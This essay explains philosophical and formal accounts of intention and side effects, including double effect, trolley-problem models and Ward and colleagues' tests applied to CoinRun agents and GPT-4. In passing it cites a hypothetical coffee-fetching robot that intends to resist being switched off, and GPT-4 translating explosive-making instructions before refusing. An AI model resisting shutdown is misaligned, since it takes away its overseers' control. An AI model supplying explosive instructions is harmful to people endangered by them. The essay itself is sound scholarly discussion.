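|---|---|---|
| It prompts further planning | Works out when the children will be in the school | Does not need to work out how to kill them |
| It rules out conflicting plans | Rejects a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the children | Can order the troop movement |
| It guides effort | Changes his target if the children move to another school | Still bombs the plant |

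Bratman's 1984 paper applies the first test to a marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down his shoes. He will plan how to get to the track by nine, but he will not look for ways to wear down the shoes. Bratman adds that if the shoes are a family heirloom and the runner notices the damage as he runs, we may say he wears them down intentionally, even though he does not intend to.

These tests give a learner something to look for besides the action itself. They work best for effects that the agent dislikes, since the agent then has no other reason to pursue them. Suppose the part of the coffee machine that makes the noise has come loose, and the customer can push it back. The effort reduces her reward by 0.1 and the noise adds 0.5, so she will push it back. She has then planned for the noise and made an effort to get it, but this doesn't show that it was among her reasons for coming.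 She may have formed a new intention when she saw the loose part.

In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci objects that the example does not fully describe the bombers' minds. If both believe that killing the children would help to win the war, it is unclear why only one of them sets out to do it. Terror Bomber's choice to kill them may then explain the moral difference better than double effect does.

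### Removing an outcome from the decision

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, turn the distinction into a calculation. They represent a decision as an influence diagram, in which arrows connect the agent's choices to their effects and the effects to the agent's utility (its reward). The calculation has three steps:

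1. Find the policy with the highest expected utility.
2. Find the best outcome that the agent can foresee under this policy, weighing the utility of each outcome by its probability.
3. Look for a set of parts of this outcome whose removal from the diagram would change the best policy, and which contains no smaller set that would do the same. The agent intends the parts in this set, and everything else it foresees is a side effect.

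They apply the definition to two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can throw a switch to divert it. In the side-track version, the diverted trolley kills one man on another track. In the loop version, the other track leads back to the five, but the trolley hits a man on the loop and his body stops it.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues count the survival of the five as 5 and the death of the one as −1. They also include a small cost for throwing a switch, which we can set at 0.1. If doing nothing is worth 0, the calculation looks like this:

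| Track | What we remove | Value of throwing the switch | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Nothing | 3.9 | Throw |
| Side track | Hitting and killing the one man | 4.9 | Throw |
| Side track | Saving the five | −1.1 | Do nothing |
| Loop | Killing the man | 4.9 | Throw |
| Loop | Hitting the man | −0.1 | Do nothing |

On the side track, the agent intends to save the five, and both the collision and the death are side effects. On the loop, the trolley stops only if it hits the man, so the agent intends the collision but not the death. This agrees with earlier research in which people judged throwing the switch less permissible on the loop than on the side track, even though it saves and kills the same number of people in both cases.

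A third layout shows why the definition has to cover a whole plan. One person is on the main track, five are on a side track, and a second switch can divert the trolley from the side track to an empty one. Throwing the first switch looks terrible by itself because it sends the trolley towards the five. But the best policy is to throw both switches and save everyone, so an agent who throws the first switch intends to throw the second as well.

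The definition also works for the coffee customer. Without the coffee, pressing would be worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and she would leave. Without the noise, it would be worth 2, and she would still press. She therefore intends to get the coffee, and the noise is a pleasant side effect. Because the definition applies to sets of outcomes, it also covers the earlier buyer who had two reasons, each sufficient alone. The best policy changes only if both are removed, so the buyer intends both.

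However, the definition assumes perfect optimisation. If the customer were soft-optimal, removing anything with a non-zero weight would change how often she pressed. Under the definition, she would then intend every effect she cares about, including those she dislikes.

### What people infer from a thrown switch

An observer usually does not know the agent's utilities, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues start from a prior over the agent's desires and the moral norms it may follow. Each combination of desires and norms leads to a best plan, and so to an intention.

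After observing an action, they use Bayes' rule to update all three together. In practice, they draw many combinations at random from the prior, work out what the agent would do in each case, and keep only the combinations that produce the observed action. The share of these in which the agent intends to kill is the probability of that intention.

To test the model, they recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read stories in which a man called Hank throws a switch and diverts a trolley onto a side track. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. There were 11 layouts, all with a single person on at least one track. For each story, participants answered whether throwing the switch was morally permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order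 not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to indicate whether Hank thought that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones should.

In every layout, participants were more likely to infer that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill. They most often inferred an intention to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when his brother was on the side track. When he sacrificed strangers to save his brother, they inferred that he valued loved ones more, and this inference was stronger when more strangers died.

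The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, and at 0.95 in a version with fewer parameters. The researchers fitted the parameters to the same answers, so the correlations show that the model can describe people's judgements, but not how well it would predict new ones. The study used only side-track layouts and did not test the loop.

Each time Hank throws the switch, he saves the people on one track and kills those on the other. The model separates the two aims mainly by its prior. The fitted prior has a 10% chance that Hank wants to kill as many people as possible and, otherwise, a 5% chance for each track that he wants to kill the people on it. This is the same kind of inference as crediting a purchase to the coffee because most people like coffee. The number of people on each track provides further evidence, since someone who values all lives equally has no reason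 to kill two strangers to save one.

People are also more likely to call an effect intentional if they disapprove of it, according to research by Joshua Knobe described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For example, suppose someone diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and kills a workman. Many of us would be more inclined to say that they intended his death than if they had diverted it to save five people. This may be a bias, but it may also be a sensible inference, because someone who kills a man to save a flower might well have wanted him dead. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' data fit either explanation, since the layouts in which Hank's action looked worst were also those in which he was most likely to want someone dead.

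### Guaranteeing an outcome instead

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a different test. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been at least as good as the one it chose, had the outcome been guaranteed under that other action too. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway.

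Formally, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative, and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if

expected reward of π ≤ expected reward of π̂ when the outcomes in Y happen as they would under π

and no smaller set satisfies this condition. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome. A recommender system may show addictive videos to keep people watching, and so intend them to watch. If a user falls asleep with the app running, the system gets its reward, but it did not intend this outcome because it could not influence it. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner gave the opposite answer, because it required an intended outcome to be the best possible one.

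Means count as intended under this definition even if they have no reward of their own. In Ward and colleagues' example, a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off, because it could skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed.

For a choice as simple as the coffee customer's, removing outcomes and guaranteeing them lead to the same conclusion. Removing a set of outcomes makes her leave if the set is worth more than the total value of pressing. Guaranteeing the set makes leaving just as good if it is worth at least that much. In both cases, what she intends depends on the price. Suppose she still values the coffee at 3 and the noise at 0.5:

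| Price | Value of pressing | Smallest sets worth more than that | What she intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.3 | Coffee and noise together (3.5) | Coffee and noise |
| 1 | 2.5 | Coffee alone (3) | Coffee |
| 3.2 | 0.3 | Coffee alone (3); noise alone (0.5) | Coffee and noise |

At a price of 0.2, she would pay for the coffee alone or the noise alone. She would leave only if the machine provided neither, or if she could have both for free, so the noise counts as intended under both tests, along with the coffee. At 3.2, the coffee alone is not worth the price, but the coffee and noise together are. Her weights are the same in every row, so what she intends depends on the price as well as on her reward. The first row is the hardest to judge, because whether she intends the noise may depend on whether she considered it when deciding to come.

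#### Testing without knowing the reward

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. The observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent intended the outcome, provided the outcome belongs to a smallest set that causes such a change. This resembles Compagno's test, except that the observer supplies the effect instead of blocking it. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent acts optimally after every such intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain.

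These conditions matter, for example, when a soft-optimal customer has weights of 3 on coffee and −1 on noise and pays one coin. Pressing is worth 1 more to her than leaving, so with a temperature of 1 she presses on 73% of mornings. If she will hear the noise whatever she does, it no longer counts against pressing, so the difference rises to 2 and she presses on 88% of mornings. Because her policy changes, the behavioural test implies that she intended a noise she dislikes. An observer could avoid this mistake by counting an outcome as intended only if guaranteeing it makes her press less often, but would still count every effect she welcomes.

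Ward and colleagues apply the test to the CoinRun agents that learned to run right. When researchers placed the coin in front of such an agent, it got the coin but kept running to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end once they had the coin, so they did intend to get it. Ward and colleagues could not check every possible set of outcomes, so they do not rule out that getting the coin was one of several reasons for the first agents' behaviour.

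They also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They instructed it to get the user to say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user's message already contained the word, but kept trying when the message mentioned an apple instead. The test therefore implies that it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". In another case, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. The model told them to call for help, but once the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had intended the user to get help.

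A third case shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the test, the model had intended to give the user this knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may instead not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive. Alternatively, the sentence may have changed how the model weighed helpfulness against harm. In both explanations, the observer meant to hold one outcome fixed but also changed something else. The tests use individual prompts, so they show how to apply the definition but not how reliable it is.

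### Side effects that are almost certain

If only aims and means count as intended, people can deny intending some terrible effects of their actions. In an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales, someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, gives the bomber a utility of 100 for the insurance, 1 for going shopping instead, and some negative number for the deaths. If that number is −50, planting the bomb has a total utility of 50, so the bomber does it even though the deaths count heavily against it.

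Under the definitions of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues and of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the owner does not intend to kill the passengers. But English law allows a jury to find the intention needed for murder if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. Lawyers call this oblique intent, as opposed to direct intent, where the person acts in order to bring about the result.

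Ashton adds oblique intent to both definitions. A side effect is obliquely intended if either of these probabilities is above a threshold C, such as 99%:

P(side effect | action)

P(side effect | action and directly intended result)

The second condition covers a bomb that has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The deaths are unlikely overall, but they are certain if the owner's plan succeeds. Without this condition, the owner could escape responsibility by choosing an unreliable bomb.

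An effect that always accompanies the goal meets the second condition automatically, as long as the agent knows about it. If the question is only whether the coffee customer intended the noise, either directly or obliquely, the learner does not need to separate the two weights. But oblique intent is a very broad category. The customer also obliquely intends to use electricity and wear out the button, and Ashton notes that the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping. A surgeon obliquely intends the wound that an operation leaves. The law therefore needs other principles to decide which of these effects people should answer for.

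Ashton writes that the definition of oblique intent makes no reference to the agent's utility function. This is true of the first condition, but the second requires a directly intended result, and the methods for finding one do use the utilities. The accounts need different information:

| Account | Reward | Causal structure | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | Known, or inferred with a prior | The decision problem as the agent sees it | Part of that decision problem |
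| Ward and colleagues, main definition | Known | The agent's own causal model | Part of that model |
| Ward and colleagues, behavioural version | Not needed | The real environment, in which the observer can fix outcomes | Must match the real environment |
| Ashton | Needed only to find a directly intended result | Needed to calculate probabilities | The agent's own probabilities |

For the first two accounts, any ambiguity in the reward carries over to the intention, so purchases at the noisy machine alone cannot show whether a buyer intends the coffee or the noise. The behavioural version avoids this problem only if the observer can provide one without the other.

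### Effects that no experiment can separate

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues drew the collision and the death as separate parts of the diagram, so on the loop track the agent intended the collision but not the death. If they had instead drawn a single part called "fatal collision", without changing anything about the trolley or the agent, removing that part would have changed the best policy, and the agent would have intended the man's death.

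Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes the worry that a bad effect which seems intended may turn out to be a side effect of something neutral that the agent intended. For example, Terror Bomber could argue that he only needs the children to appear dead until the war is over. FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, reports that Jonathan Bennett and others have concluded that people can apply the distinction almost arbitrarily.

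Some closely linked effects are difficult but possible to separate. An observer could offer Terror Bomber a way to fake the deaths. If he accepted, this would be evidence that he only needed people to appear dead. Separating effects is harder when one guarantees the other. Nobody can survive beheading, so an observer cannot test whether an executioner would still behead someone who would survive it. The observer can still offer the executioner another way to cause the death. If the executioner has no interest in it, the death is probably not the aim, but this is indirect evidence about the beheading.

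The hardest cases involve one event with two descriptions. For example, "the customer receives a cup from the machine" and "the machine delivers a cup to the customer" describe the same event. As features, they have the same value in every possible environment, so no choice could reveal how she divides her weight between them. The reward function is the same however she divides that weight. But if actions are intentional only under certain descriptions, as Anscombe thought, we may still ask which description the customer has in mind.

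While an agent falsely believes that two descriptions of the same event refer to different events, its choices can reveal which one it wants. In a well-known example that Ward and colleagues discuss, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The pedestrian's death is the uncle's death, but Louis thinks they are different people, so an observer could learn from his choices which of them he wants dead. Once he knows they are the same person, no choice can distinguish the two descriptions.

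#### Quine's rabbit

W. V. Quine described a similar problem for meaning in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist studying an unknown language hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist will probably translate this as "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part". Whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached rabbit parts, and anyone who points to one points to the other, so watching more rabbits doesn't help the linguist choose between the two translations.

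The linguist could point to an ear and then to a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai. The linguist's interpretation of the answer depends on the translation of "the same". If it means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a speaker talking about rabbit parts will answer yes, just as one talking about whole rabbits would. Changing the translation of "the same" compensates for changing the translation of "gavagai", much as a reversed planner compensates for a reversed reward. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct, beyond what speakers are disposed to say and do.

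The same difficulty arises for intention. We would naturally say that a hunter intends to catch a rabbit, not a collection of undetached rabbit parts, but no trap could catch one without the other. A follower of Quine could conclude that there is no further fact about which one she intends. Anyone who disagrees has to explain what makes one description correct.

#### Four replies

One reply is to treat whatever an intended effect guarantees as intended too. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp) opens with a line from the Talmud that rejects the excuse of someone who cuts off a chicken's head and denies responsibility for its death. This reply defeats Terror Bomber's excuse only if appearing dead guarantees being dead. It also counts too much as intended. If destroying the munitions plant is certain to destroy the school, the reply implies that Strategic Bomber also intends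 to kill the children, so the two bombers no longer differ in what they intend.

Another reply is that the excuses are plainly sophistry. *Plans and their Accomplishment* discusses someone at a zoo who sets out to kill the first mammal they see, which turns out to be a human being, and who then claims to have intended only to kill a mammal. The paper argues that such examples fail as objections to double effect because everyone recognises the claim as absurd. This may be enough for a moral judgement, but a learner would still need a rule for recognising absurd descriptions.

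According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Warren Quinn instead asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to benefit from their involvement. Terror Bomber uses the children in this way whether he needs them dead or only apparently dead, so Quinn's test does not require a choice between these close descriptions of the harm. The agent on the loop track also uses the man, but Strategic Bomber doesn't use the children at all. The test also covers a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others, because he uses his own body, but most people think he acts permissibly. Quinn allowed for such cases by requiring a greater benefit to justify this kind of harm rather than prohibiting it completely.

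The remaining reply is that the agent's own reasoning determines the right description. Roughley holds that someone who chooses a package aims at the part they think justifies the choice. Terror Bomber intends to kill the children if his reasoning was "if I kill them, the enemy will give up". The hunter intends to catch a rabbit because she thought about rabbits, not their undetached parts. This is close to Anscombe's view, since she uses the question "Why?" to ask for the agent's reasons.

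Roughley also discusses a danger that Blaise Pascal saw in this approach. If people could choose the description under which they act, they could make almost anything permissible by directing their attention to a harmless part of it. Roughley answers that we need an analysis of intention to tell whether people can choose this freely. In his account, the harmless effect must be what the bomber took to justify his decision when he made it, and repeating a harmless description to himself while he drops the bombs is not enough.

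Even an honest and complete record of someone's reasoning may not always show which description of their goal is right. The customer has probably never wondered whether she wants to receive the cup or wants the machine to deliver it. If she hasn't, her reasoning contains no basis for choosing between the two descriptions, and there may be nothing more for the learner to discover.
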